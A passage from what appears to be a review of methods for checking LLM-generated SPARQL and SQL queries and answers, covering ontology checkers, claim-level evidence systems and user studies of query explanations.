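Accuracy rose from 42.88% on the first attempt to 72.55% with repairs. The system gave no answer to 8% of the questions and a wrong answer to 19.44%. The gain was largest for simple questions on complicated schemas, where accuracy rose from 17.20% to 76.33%.

The overall gain of 30 percentage points is probably too high, because the 42.88% baseline counts only queries that were correct and passed the check on the first try. In Allemang and Sequeda's earlier work, the same prompt without a check scored 54.2%, which would make the gain about 18 points. Some of this difference may come from correct queries that the check sent for repair, but they didn't report how often the check rejected correct queries. They also didn't compare their method with simply asking GPT-4 to try again.

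About 30% of the rule violations came from rules against returning internal identifiers instead of readable names, which have little to do with whether a query answers the question. GPT-4 saw neither the question nor the ontology during a repair, so a rewritten query could satisfy the ontology while moving further from what the user asked. Allemang and Sequeda work at data.world, which sells a product containing the check. They acknowledge that the check treats classes as disjoint unless one is a subclass of the other, so it could wrongly flag a query about a company that is both a customer and a supplier.

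Smeros and colleagues built a system that checks queries against a schema drawn from the data, and its accuracy fell when they removed this check. *LLM-based SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language over Federated Knowledge Graphs* (2024), an earlier test of the approach with 13 questions, reports that validation was especially valuable for smaller models. But the validator in the later system also returns syntax and execution errors, so the schema may account for only part of its benefit. A change in final accuracy also can't show how many correct queries a checker flagged.

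### The UniProt experiment

Orzechowski and colleagues measured catches and false alarms separately. They compared three kinds of ontology:

- The curated ontology is the one that UniProt publishes.
- The data-derived ontology is a summary of the data. It allows a combination of classes and properties if it occurs at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the LLM-generated ontologies from the same summary and some sample entries. For three of them, the researchers masked the names, so that the model couldn't easily recall UniProt's own ontology.

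The researchers generated 210 questions from seven templates, each with a reference query. Two Claude models and five open-weight models answered each question three times, without an ontology in the prompt. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that a program could check. About 15.5% of the checked answers were wrong.

For comparison, they tested earlier checkers and a model judge. The judge was the agent's own model, which read the question, query, results and answer. The last column of the table gives the share of flagged answers that were wrong.

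| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Curated and data-derived together | 19.5% | 17.8% | 16.7% |
| Ontology-based Query Check, all rules | 87.8% | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| The same without its output rules | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| SPARQL-LLM's validator | 5.5% | 6.5% | 13.5% |
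| Model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

Flagging answers at random would pick a wrong one 15.5% of the time. The curated ontology did only 1.6 points better (95% interval −2.3 to 6.3), so its flags may have been no better than random. It flagged roughly 580 answers, about 480 of which were correct. The masked ontologies flagged 5.0% of the wrong answers and 1.8% of the correct ones.

The full Ontology-based Query Check flagged almost everything, probably because these agents had to return identifiers, which its output rules forbid. SPARQL-LLM's validator may have done poorly because the agents could run their queries before answering and so had already removed many of the errors it detects.

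To find the source of the false alarms, the researchers switched on the curated ontology's axioms one kind at a time. Class-membership checks alone flagged only 0.6% of the correct answers. Adding domain and range axioms raised this to 8.8%, and requiring every term to be declared raised it to 16.8%. The domain and range flags were no more accurate than random ones. The seven pairs of disjoint classes added no new flags.

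Two annotators also examined 32 false alarms from four graphs. They agreed that 17 were due to undeclared terms and 11 to the closed-world reading.

False alarms were far more common on a private graph of nearly a billion triples, where the checker using the curated ontology flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Much of the data used different names from the ontology. An expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, but the false-alarm rate then rose to between 70% and 85%, perhaps because more of the axioms now applied.

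The curated check was more useful on 170 human-written questions about UniProt, of which Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 11.8% correctly. It flagged 34.3% of the wrong answers, and its flags were 8.7 points more accurate than random ones. But on human-written questions about Rhea, it did no better than chance.

### Why planted errors flatter a checker

The researchers also inserted thousands of errors of known kinds into correct queries. The last two columns give the catch rates.

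| Planted fault | Queries returning no rows | Curated | Data-derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Swap for an item of a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
| Swap for a constant of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The checker built from the curated ontology caught 60.1% of the planted faults but only 18.9% of the real errors, and the one built from the data-derived ontology caught 75.6% and 8.2%. A rule that flags every empty result caught more planted faults than either (79.2%), with no false alarms, but only 2.5% of the real errors. An agent that sees an empty result can revise its query before answering, so the errors that remain usually return plausible rows.

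Empty results explain only part of the gap. Among the planted faults that still returned rows, the curated ontology caught 54.3% and the data-derived one 62.1%. Most of the planted faults put a term where it doesn't belong, which is what these checkers are built to detect. Real errors more often combine suitable terms in the wrong way. When the annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no ontology check had flagged, they agreed that 21 followed a wrong path through the graph and 13 had a wrong filter or scope. *KGVoyager* attributes 20 of 156 complete failures to queries with the right terms but the wrong constraints, direction or join path.

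The changes of meaning included replacing a minimum with a maximum, or counting distinct items instead of all items. These changes don't alter any types, so an ontology check can't detect them. One LLM-generated ontology flagged 25.7% of these faults, but it also flagged 29.4% of the correct queries, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. The model judge, which had access to the question, caught all 41 of these faults it was given. Across all kinds of planted faults, the judge caught about 98%, but it caught only 40.3% of the real errors.

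### Which findings were fixed in advance

Orzechowski and colleagues registered their main claims, tests and margins before running any test question. Three of these confirmatory claims held up:

- On the planted-fault test, the curated ontology flagged 8.6 points more of the correct queries than the data-derived one and caught 22.3 points fewer of the swaps between types.
- It also flagged 15.7 points more of the correct queries than the masked LLM-generated ontologies.
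- Agents were 2.1 points more accurate with the data-derived ontology in their prompt than with the curated one.

The preregistered comparison of checkers used planted faults, which are a poor guide to real errors. The catch and false-alarm rates on real answers, including the 18.9% and 16.8%, are more relevant, but all of them are exploratory. The results for the model judge and the other graphs are also exploratory.

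Two design choices favored the data-derived ontology. The researchers built it from the same graph they tested it on, so it could not flag any combination that occurs there at least five times. They also used its table of combinations to choose the swaps between types, so nearly all the swaps produced combinations it did not allow. Its advantage came from swaps between distant types. For the closest types, the advantage was only 1.3 points and may be zero. Its low false-alarm rate is also less impressive because it missed more than nine in ten real errors.

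### What happens after a flag

A flag can lead an agent to correct a wrong answer or to spoil a right one. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorLLM*, express the net effect for text-to-SQL as

```
change in accuracy = (wrong flagged × share fixed − right flagged × share spoiled) / all answers
```

In the UniProt experiment, the agent retried each flagged answer once, after receiving the checker's reason for flagging it. The numbers of flagged answers below are calculated from the published rates.

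| | Curated ontology | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | about 100 | about 210 |
| Fixed by the retry | 28 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | about 480 | about 460 |
| Spoiled by the retry | 5 | 83 |
| Net change | +23 | −43 |

Over the 3,383 checked answers, retries after a curated flag raised accuracy by about 0.7 points, and retries after a flag from the judge lowered it by about 1.3 points. The judge's flags were right more often than the curated ones, but when the agents retried, they corrected only 19% of the wrong answers it had flagged and replaced 18% of the correct ones with wrong answers. At those rates, retrying helps only if at least about half the flagged answers are wrong, and only 31.3% of those flagged by the judge were.

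The curated ontology did little harm because the agents kept almost all the correct answers it flagged. They may have found a complaint about an undeclared term easier to dismiss than a plausible argument about the question's meaning, because the query had worked. Orzechowski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In the preregistered comparison, telling agents which constraint had failed produced no reliable gain in accuracy over only asking them to check again. Agents told the constraint fixed more of the wrong answers with a curated flag (28.3% compared with 20.2%), but they also made more of the correct ones wrong (1.0% compared with 0.2%).

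Hong and colleagues observed in text-to-SQL that models tend to change a correct query when told it is wrong. On BIRD, a self-correction prompt raised the accuracy of plain GPT-4o from 55.9% to 58.2% but lowered that of a stronger system from 71.4% to 61.3%. A retry that helps one model can harm a more accurate one, because more of the answers it might change are already correct. Two specialized repair methods also lowered the stronger system's accuracy, while Hong and colleagues' method, which trains a model to recognize 12 kinds of error before any repair, raised it to 72.3%.

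The check's results also depend on which ontology is in the agent's prompt. The share of wrong answers that the curated check caught was 14.3 points lower when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one. Putting the data-derived ontology in the prompt and checking against the curated one gave a gain of 1.0 point on UniProt after one retry. But on a small corporate graph, the same arrangement lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8, by 3.8 points.

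An agent could show the flag to the user instead of retrying. For comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues cite Google's rule that code-checking tools must keep effective false positives below 10% so that programmers continue to trust them. On the generated UniProt questions, about 83% of the curated ontology's flags and 69% of the judge's flags were on correct answers.

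## Prototypes that attach checkable evidence to each claim

The checkers described so far judge an answer after the agent writes it, and many of the answers they flag are correct. Other systems supply evidence with the answer, linking each claim to something a program or a person can test, such as a cell in the result, a query, or a few rows of the data.

### Binding each number to a stored value

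Numbers are the easiest claims to check. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a rule for displaying them. The tool that fetches the data gives every value an identifier and records its indicator, place, year and unit. The model has to put each number it takes from the data inside a tag with that identifier. Before the reply appears, an ordinary program looks up each tag and compares the number with the stored value.

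If they match, the program adds a verified mark; otherwise it adds a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark. Only the program that draws the page can add a mark, so the model cannot fake one by writing "verified" or a tick in its reply.

The application's developers decide what counts as a match. In Solatorio's example, the stored growth rate of the Philippine economy in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and because the policy required an exact match, the user saw a warning. Other policies allow rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or a margin of error if the text includes a word like "about". The rounding rule is too lenient as written, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the stored value is 5.7 and the policy rounds to whole numbers, a reply of 6.4 passes, since both round to 6. Rounding only the stored value would be safer.

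Solatorio proves that every number with a verified mark matches a stored value under the chosen policy, which follows from how the program assigns the marks. The check takes one lookup per number and would have caught the Chicago agent's miscopied arrest total if the model had tagged it. But it is unclear how often models tag their numbers. Solatorio mentions "reasonable recall" in early experiments but gives no figures.

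The mark also covers only the number, not the words around it. Suppose a reply states that North's average is 250 but tags the 250 with the identifier of South's average. The number still gets the mark because it matches the stored value. A reader could find the mistake by opening the details behind the mark, and a stricter program could catch it by also comparing the region in the sentence with the region in the record.

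### Checking one sentence claim by claim

To see how far this kind of check can go, suppose the analyst's agent runs the correct query without `LIMIT 1` and adds a count of customers:

| region | customers | average |
|---|---|---|
| South | 1 | 250 |
| North | 2 | 200 |

It then reports: "South has the highest average revenue per active paying customer, at 250 across two customers, 25% more than North's 200, because its contracts are larger." This sentence contains at least seven claims.

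| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| South's average is 250 | South's `average` cell is 250 | Pass |
| North's average is 200 | North's `average` cell is 200 | Pass |
| South's average covers two customers | South's `customers` cell is 1 | Fail |
| South's average is the highest | Both rows, ranked by average | Pass |
| South's average is 25% higher than North's | (250 − 200) / 200 = 0.25 | Pass |
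| The averages cover active paying customers | The query's `WHERE` line | Pass |
| South leads because its contracts are larger | None | Not checkable |

Only the claims about 250, 200 and "two customers" each correspond to a single cell. Solatorio's program would give no mark to the 25%, because it doesn't yet cover values calculated from other values. It also doesn't cover the ranking or the description of the customers. A program can still check all three by calculating the percentage, comparing all the rows for the ranking, and comparing the description with the text of the query. If the agent had left out the filter for active customers, only the comparison with the `WHERE` line would fail.

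No column describes contracts. Even if one did, a query could show only that South has larger contracts and a higher average, not that one caused the other. The agent should mark the reason as its own guess or leave it out.

*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split sentences into claims in two passes. The model first lists the claims in each sentence, then rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "its contracts" with "South's contracts". If the model misses a claim in the first pass, *Evergreen* never checks it.

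### Turning a claim into a query

The ranking of South and North is easy to check because the result has only two rows. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snowflake, wanted to check summaries of thousands of customer reviews or support conversations. The source text is often too long for a model to read at once, and a claim may concern all of it. For example, a summary might claim that every McDonald's location in a dataset has multiple complaints about poor service.

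Their system, Evergreen, has a language model translate such a claim into a query. For the McDonald's claim, the query works as follows:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether it complains about poor service.
2. An ordinary program counts the complaints for each location.
3. The program checks that every location has at least two.

The language model judges only one review at a time, and the program does the counting. The same method works for rankings and for claims about some rows, all rows, or a number or share of them.

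Most of the cost of checking a claim comes from having a model read every row, so Evergreen stops as soon as the verdict is certain. To check that most of 1,000 reviews are positive, it can stop after finding 501 that are positive or 500 that are not. If a claim needs only a few examples, Evergreen first searches for the rows most likely to settle it. When Lee and colleagues turned off early stopping, the cost of checking the claims it applied to rose by a factor of 9.5 on average.

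For some claims, Evergreen reads rows in random order and estimates the share that fits the claim. Its statistical method remains valid no matter how often Evergreen checks whether it can stop. With the experiment's settings, it accepts a claim about all rows once it is 95% confident that the claim holds for at least 95% of them. It rejects the claim if it finds a counterexample first, but it can easily miss a handful of counterexamples among thousands of rows.

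Evergreen also cites rows as evidence, using an extension of provenance polynomials that covers negation. One row is enough to support a claim that some reviewer liked the chicken salad, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all reviewers. Claims about exact counts need far more evidence. To show that exactly 240 of 1,197 conversations concern login problems, Evergreen has to cite all 1,197, more than most users would read, because it must also show that the other 957 do not.

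The researchers tested Evergreen on 32 claims, half of them false, covering six sets of restaurant reviews and support conversations. The table compares Evergreen with a model that reads as many rows as fit in its prompt, and with a model that writes its own program, which can call other models. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per claim | Time per claim |
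|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 reads the rows | 94% | 38% | $0.95 | 47 s |
| Model writes its own program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads rows | 79% | 10% | $1.29 | 199 s |
| Evergreen with Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 13% | $5.05 | 261 s |
| Evergreen with Qwen3-VL | 92% | 19% | $0.18 | 228 s |

With Opus, Evergreen caught all 16 false claims and wrongly flagged two of the 16 true ones. Without its cost-saving methods, it reached the same accuracy at $15.88 per claim. Close rankings and exact counts were difficult even for Opus. About 6% of the rows Evergreen cited with Opus did not support the point it cited them for, and this share rose to 18% with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

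These rates are rough because the test had so few claims. The test also probably favors Evergreen, because the correct verdicts came from hand-written queries of the kind Evergreen uses, with three models voting on each row. The votes seem reliable, since one of the researchers judged 104 of these decisions without seeing the votes and matched the vote on 98.1% of them.

The analyst's `customers` table has no free text, so an ordinary query could check claims about it without having a model read any rows. Most of the time and money would go to translating the claim into a query, which took about ten seconds and five cents per claim in the experiment. The researchers found that every generated query was equivalent to the one they had written by hand. They had told the model what vague words meant, for instance that a "common" criticism is one that at least 10% of reviewers make. Without such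 definitions, the model would have to choose a threshold itself, and the user might have a different one in mind.

### Finding the rows that reproduce an answer

Lin and colleagues found that asking a model for its sources is unreliable when the model reads the data itself instead of writing a query. They gave each model only the sentences it had named as sources and asked the same question again. The answer stayed the same 37% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

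Their system, BLIP, searches for a part of the text that does reproduce the answer. The search has two stages:

1. BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how similar they are to the question and answer. It then gives the model the top block, the top two, and so on, until the original answer returns. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search.
2. It removes sentences from the blocks that are left. After each successful removal, it tries to remove twice as many at once, and when the answer changes, it puts them back and tries one sentence again.

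BLIP repeats the second stage until removing any single remaining sentence would change the answer. Lin and colleagues call such a set minimal.

They tested BLIP on 500 questions from each of five collections of documents, including scientific papers and contracts. The evidence always reproduced the answer, as the method guarantees, and was about 3% to 11% as long as the document. Finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question and took about 4 to 10 seconds. Removing sentences one at a time from the full text would have cost over 100 times as much as answering and taken more than two hours per document on one collection.

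On questions about tables with known sources, BLIP found exactly the right rows 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 58% to 83% for models asked to list them. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's evidence at 4.75 out of 5 and that of passages chosen by similarity to the question and answer at 3.1.

Evidence can lead a model to the same answer without being a good reason for it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when a scientific paper was published. A line in its reference list gives the same year for a different paper, so a model that sees only this line may still answer correctly. BLIP can therefore look for several separate pieces of evidence, and finding up to five raised the cost to about 1.8 times that of answering the original question.

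The method is least useful for averages and comparisons. Lin and colleagues give the example of the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for which 3 alone is a minimal set of evidence. The analyst's question has the same problem. If a model reads the four rows and answers "South", Calder's row alone reproduces this answer, because South is then the only region in the table. But South's first place also depends on the rows for Arden and Brook. If the model had wrongly answered "North", Arden's row alone could reproduce that too, so the wrong answer would come with evidence that looks just as good.

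Lin and colleagues recommend SQL and ordinary database provenance for questions that need exact conditions. BLIP is better suited to columns of free text, such as notes about each customer.

### Showing the steps that ran

Another way to make an explanation faithful is to make it part of the calculation. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Plan-of-SQLs that does this. A language model first writes a plan in plain English, in which each step may use at most one condition on one column. The model then translates the steps into SQL one at a time. The database runs each query on the table left by the previous step, and the last query returns the answer.

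For the analyst's question, the plan could look like this:

| Step shown to the user | SQL condition or operation | Table after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep active customers | `status = 'active'` | All four customers |
| Keep paying accounts | `account_type = 'paying'` | Arden, Brook, Calder |
| Average the revenue in each region | `AVG(revenue)`, grouped by region | North 200, South 250 |
| Put the highest average first | `ORDER BY average DESC` | South 250, North 200 |
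| Keep the first row | `LIMIT 1` | South 250 |

The user sees the English steps and the table at each stage, with the relevant rows, columns and cells highlighted. The user can then spot errors that a description of the whole query would hide. If the second step looked for accounts other than `free trial`, it would remove nobody, and the analyst would see Dunn still in the table. But she would be unlikely to notice Dunn in a table of thousands of customers.

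The user sees an English description of each step, not the SQL that ran. Nguyen and colleagues left out the SQL because it overwhelmed people in their user studies. They argue that each step is so small that its English and SQL versions are equivalent, so they tested how useful the explanations were instead of measuring their faithfulness. But a model translates each step and could make a mistake. Showing the SQL on request would let an expert check the translation.

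When a query fails to run, however, a language model answers the question directly, without SQL. This happened for 3.16% of the statements in TabFact, a benchmark of true and false statements about tables, and 13.58% of the questions in WikiTQ, another benchmark. An interface should tell users when no chain of SQL steps produced the answer.

The next table compares the accuracy of Plan-of-SQLs and three other methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. The other methods also break questions into parts, but each uses a language model for some of the table processing or for the final answer. The scores include the answers that Plan-of-SQLs gave without SQL.

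| Method | TabFact | WikiTQ | Model calls per WikiTQ question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-of-SQLs | 82.70% | 59.32% | 4 |
| Binder | 84.63% | 58.86% | 50 |
| Chain-of-Table | 84.24% | 55.60% | Up to 25 |
| DATER | 80.98% | 58.83% | 100 |

Plan-of-SQLs therefore loses little or no accuracy and needs far fewer calls. Running the steps in SQL matters most on WikiTQ, where accuracy fell to 27.05% when a language model transformed the tables itself. Allowing larger steps instead lowered accuracy only to 50.02%. GPT-4o-mini is old, and newer models would probably score higher with any of these methods.

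### How people and models rated the steps

Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanations on TabFact by asking judges to rank explanations from four methods, predict the system's answer from the explanation alone, and decide whether a given answer was correct.

The human participants, 32 computer science students, did only the prediction task and gave about 200 responses for each method. They predicted the system's answer correctly 93.00% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs, compared with 86.50% for DATER and 83.68% for a single SQL query. Participants chose which type of explanation they worked with, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gap.

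Three OpenAI models also acted as judges and gave Plan-of-SQLs an average rank between 1.01 and 1.55, where 1 is best. With its explanations, they predicted the system's answer 82% to 85% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini had only a self-explanation that a model had written after answering, its accuracy fell from 81.61% to 65.98% at predicting answers and from 76.74% to 68.03% at judging whether answers were correct.

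The results are less impressive for judging correctness, which matters most to the analyst. The three models were right 72% to 77% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs, and two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, reached 80% and 78%. But 82.70% of the system's answers on TabFact were correct, so a judge could have done better on the full benchmark by accepting every answer. On WikiTQ, a judge who accepted every answer would have been right about 59% of the time, while the OpenAI models reached 72% to 74%, so the explanations were more useful there.

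A faithful explanation makes the system's steps easy to follow, but a reader must also compare them with the question to find a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues report that most of the system's errors come from the plan, which often omits a necessary condition or puts steps in the wrong order. If the plan for the analyst's question omitted the step about paying accounts, every remaining step would still be described and executed correctly, so she would have to notice that a step was missing.

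### What the evidence costs and leaves out

Looking up a number to check a claim is almost instant, while Evergreen needs minutes per claim. Checking ten claims from a summary of reviews one after another would take about 43 minutes and cost about $50 with Opus. With Qwen3-VL, it would take 38 minutes and cost less than $2. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait. In the experiment, reusing the model's earlier answers halved the total cost of checking the claims that could share them. Evergreen is better suited to a report that many people will read than to a quick question.

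Zhang points out that checking a claim by running something again may also fail because the data may have changed, an outside service may not allow a repeat, or a language model may answer differently the second time. For example, if a customer joins between the reply and the check, a figure that was correct when the agent wrote it could fail. Solatorio's program avoids this by comparing each number with the value the model originally received.

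A system can make a larger share of its reply verifiable by including less in it. For example, if the agent gave only South's and North's averages, every number would get a mark, but the analyst would have to work out the ranking herself. Strict rules also produce warnings about harmless differences, such as 5.69% in place of 5.69201612823412%. If a model often leaves its numbers untagged, users may distrust the whole system even though the numbers are right.

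None of these systems can detect incomplete data from the evidence alone. In Zhang's example of 343 reachable accounts, the agent received only the first 100. If the tool stored 100 as the number of accounts found, a reply of "100 accounts" would match that number and be marked as verified. A chain of small steps has the same weakness, because each step can be correct for the rows it received. Zhang therefore proposes that each step pass a record of the missing data to the next, so that a later count cannot appear complete when the original data were not.

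The evidence also doesn't show whether the agent understood the question, so a reply about the wrong quarter could still get a mark for every number. Solatorio warns that users may take these marks as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct, and recommends studying how people respond to them.

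## Studies of people who rely on the explanations

An explanation protects people only if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. An analyst may like a step-by-step description and trust the answer more because of it, yet still overlook a missing step. Liking an explanation, trusting an answer and detecting an error are separate outcomes, and the rankings that put Plan-of-SQLs first mainly measured how much people liked the explanations.

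To measure how well people detect wrong answers, researchers have to show them both right and wrong ones. Researchers can then calculate a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for people, as they do for automatic checkers.

### Judging answers with three kinds of explanation

Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, ran such a test with 97 undergraduates who had no programming background. Each student saw 30 database questions with a text-to-SQL model's answers and decided whether each answer was right. The students could look at sample rows from the tables but not at the SQL. The model was a version of T5-base, far weaker than current models, and 17 of its 30 answers were right. Each student saw one of three kinds of explanation:

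- The low-transparency explanation gave only the model's confidence in its query.
- The medium one also highlighted the words in the question that had most influenced the query.
- The high one gave the confidence score and described each step of the query in English, with the rows at that step and the influential words.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | All judgments correct | Time per question |
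|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49.5% | 31.2% | 60.4% | 17 s |
| Medium | 48.6% | 31.4% | 59.9% | 18 s |
| High | 45.3% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 36 s |

A student who accepted every answer would have been right 56.7% of the time. All three groups did only slightly better, even though the software showed them after each question whether they had judged the answer correctly.

The high group accepted about four percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than the low group did. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the longer explanations made students more willing to accept answers but no better at judging them. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the three explanations was better than none.

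The confidence scores were little help because they were all above 95%, even for wrong answers. The medium explanation did not say what the query did, so a student could not have used it to find a missing filter. Rai and colleagues still favor this version, because the students who saw it were the only group whose accuracy rose during the session, and their trust in the system changed least. But their overall accuracy was no higher than that of the other groups, and stable trust is a doubtful advantage when 13 of 30 answers are wrong. Trust fell in all three groups, which may only mean that the students had noticed the errors.

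### Editing the steps

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a system that lets people correct a query by editing its description. STEPS splits the SQL into clauses, translates each into an English step using fixed rules, and lists the steps in the order the database executes them. Users can change, add or delete steps. A program makes simple changes, such as replacing a column name, directly in the SQL. For other changes, a trained model rewrites only the affected clause. The analyst could add a step that keeps only paying accounts, whereas users of the Cypher system by Pusch and colleagues ask for such a change in a message.

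Tian and colleagues tested STEPS with 24 people, ten of whom had never used SQL. Participants had ten minutes for eight tasks with each of three tools: STEPS; DIY, in which users replace parts of a query through drop-down menus; and MISP, in which users answer yes-or-no questions about columns.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
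| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |

All 24 participants ranked STEPS as the most usable tool. Participants also felt most confident and got the most correct results with it. People who knew SQL did about as well as those who didn't.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from editing, because no group could read the steps without being able to edit them, and nobody could edit the SQL directly. Tian and colleagues also did not report how often people recognized that the first query was wrong. In a separate simulation, a program that always found the faulty step and described the right one raised an older model's accuracy from 57.6% to 97.9%. STEPS can therefore repair most errors once someone finds them, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in finding them.

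*SQLucid*, a later system, combines explanations with visual highlights and direct editing. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) report in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* that the 30 participants in its study got 85% of their tasks right and rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7 on average. All the participants were university students. *SQLucid* (2024) treats their confidence as a proxy for how accurate they thought they were, but a high average doesn't show whether they were less confident about the 15% they got wrong.

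*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) provides evidence against step-by-step explanations. Its 26 participants repaired wrong queries written by older models, completing an average of 22 tasks each. They could edit the SQL directly or use one of three tools.

| Method | Repaired correctly | Ranked most useful by | Ranked least useful by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 7 | 6 |
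| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 13 | 0 |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 5 | 4 |
| Chatbot | 53% | 1 | 16 |

The differences in accuracy could easily have been due to chance, although half the participants liked the step-by-step explanations best. Most people found these explanations useful for locating an error, but half did not find them useful for repairing it. One reason is that the menus could replace parts of a query but not add a missing clause. The analyst would have had to write the trial filter herself in SQL. STEPS removes this limit, which may explain why it did better.

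This study did not test whether people can tell that a query is wrong, because every query was wrong. The comparison between groups is also somewhat weakened because the researchers counted a task as direct editing when participants ignored the tool on offer, so people partly chose their own group.

### How analysts check an analysis

In both of these experiments, people worked with the query or its steps. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) also gave people the data at each stage. The 22 participants worked at a large software company and had experience with data analysis. They checked answers that an early version of OpenAI's Code Interpreter had produced by writing Python. Eight of the ten tasks contained an error. Each person saw between one and four tasks, for a total of 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty answers.

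In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began with the procedure (the English explanation and the code). They often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. This order is risky when the procedure sounds reasonable. One task asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, but the code matched only the brand "Nivea". Participants found the mistake by looking at the original table, which also listed a brand called "Nivea Men". A faithful description of the code would not have revealed the mistake to someone who didn't know the data.

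Another task was to find how many items bought in November were returned. The program added up the returned units when it should have counted the different products. One participant worked out from the explanation and code what the result should look like and accepted the answer when the table matched, but this check could not reveal the error.

Gu and colleagues do not report what share of the faulty answers participants caught. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks, so at least five of the 39 faulty answers apparently raised no suspicion. People may miss more errors in ordinary use, because these participants first practiced on a task with an error and knew they were looking for mistakes.

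### Studies with newer models

Ipeirotis and Zheng compared a commercial product built on GPT-4o with writing SQL by hand. Twenty people who knew SQL, ten in each group, answered 12 questions from BIRD with hints about the columns to use. The product displayed its SQL, and users could edit it before running it. Product users took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. The accuracy gap may be due to chance, and it shrinks to 14 points without one person whose system kept timing out.

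More than half of the wrong answers in both groups were silent failures. For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten people using the product submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in a name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others and returned 39 instead of 21. They could read SQL, and the faulty condition was on the screen in a short query.

The researchers also compared what participants said aloud with whether their answers were right. Each cell gives the share of tasks answered correctly.

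| Remarks during the task | Generated SQL | Hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Some satisfaction | 57% | 65% |
| No satisfaction | 38% | 67% |
| Some confusion | 31% | 57% |
| No confusion | 67% | 88% |

Satisfaction did not reliably indicate a correct answer, but confusion was a better sign of problems. These findings come from only 11 usable recordings, four of them from people using the product. Some remarks were about an intermediate step, so not all of them express trust in the final answer.

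In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people up to four difficult faulty queries to debug, with 20 minutes for each. Participants could use ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) for three of the queries and only a search engine for the fourth. With ChatGPT, they completed 32 of 43 tasks and got 23 right. They correctly answered 14 of 24 questions testing their understanding. Their median trust in ChatGPT's responses was 6 out of 7.

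People who had only a search engine completed five of 16 tasks and got one right. ChatGPT therefore probably helped a great deal, although Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. But when the researchers had GPT-5.4 debug the queries by itself, it was right in 90% to 100% of runs. Time limits explain part of the difference, since people ran out of time or gave up on 11 of the 43 tasks.

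Another likely reason is that people often did not tell ChatGPT what the query was for. Of 60 prompts about SQL, 33 included neither the task's requirements nor the schema. Without the requirements, ChatGPT could not check whether a query met them. Some people deliberately left information out because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. One left out the requirements to avoid influencing how ChatGPT interpreted the query.

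Few participants did useful checks of their own. One ran the faulty query on a small invented table, much as an invented-database checker does, and another asked ChatGPT for test cases designed to expose errors. Two others said they would have built test data given more time.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

The evidence that fluent explanations increase reliance on wrong answers is that students in the high-transparency group accepted slightly more wrong answers, and that an explanation reassured analysts about a faulty result. One student described the AI as "often wrong but still convincing". Rai and colleagues also cite an experiment on simpler decisions, in which making people think before accepting advice reduced their overreliance. People preferred and trusted the less demanding designs, even when they did worse with them. A company that chose its explanations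 by user ratings could therefore choose ones that users do worse with.

The evidence that people benefit from explanations they can inspect and edit comes mainly from STEPS and *SQLucid*. Their gains are much larger than the four-point difference among the students, but they concern final queries, whereas the students only judged answers. Both findings could be true, because a person might accept too many answers after reading an explanation and still repair more queries when the explanation makes repairs easy. The repair study with no gain shows that a popular step-by-step display is not enough to improve repair.

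None of these experiments compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. STEPS generates its descriptions by fixed rules, so its users could generally rely on them to match the query, which they could not assume if a language model had written the descriptions.

### Showing alternatives
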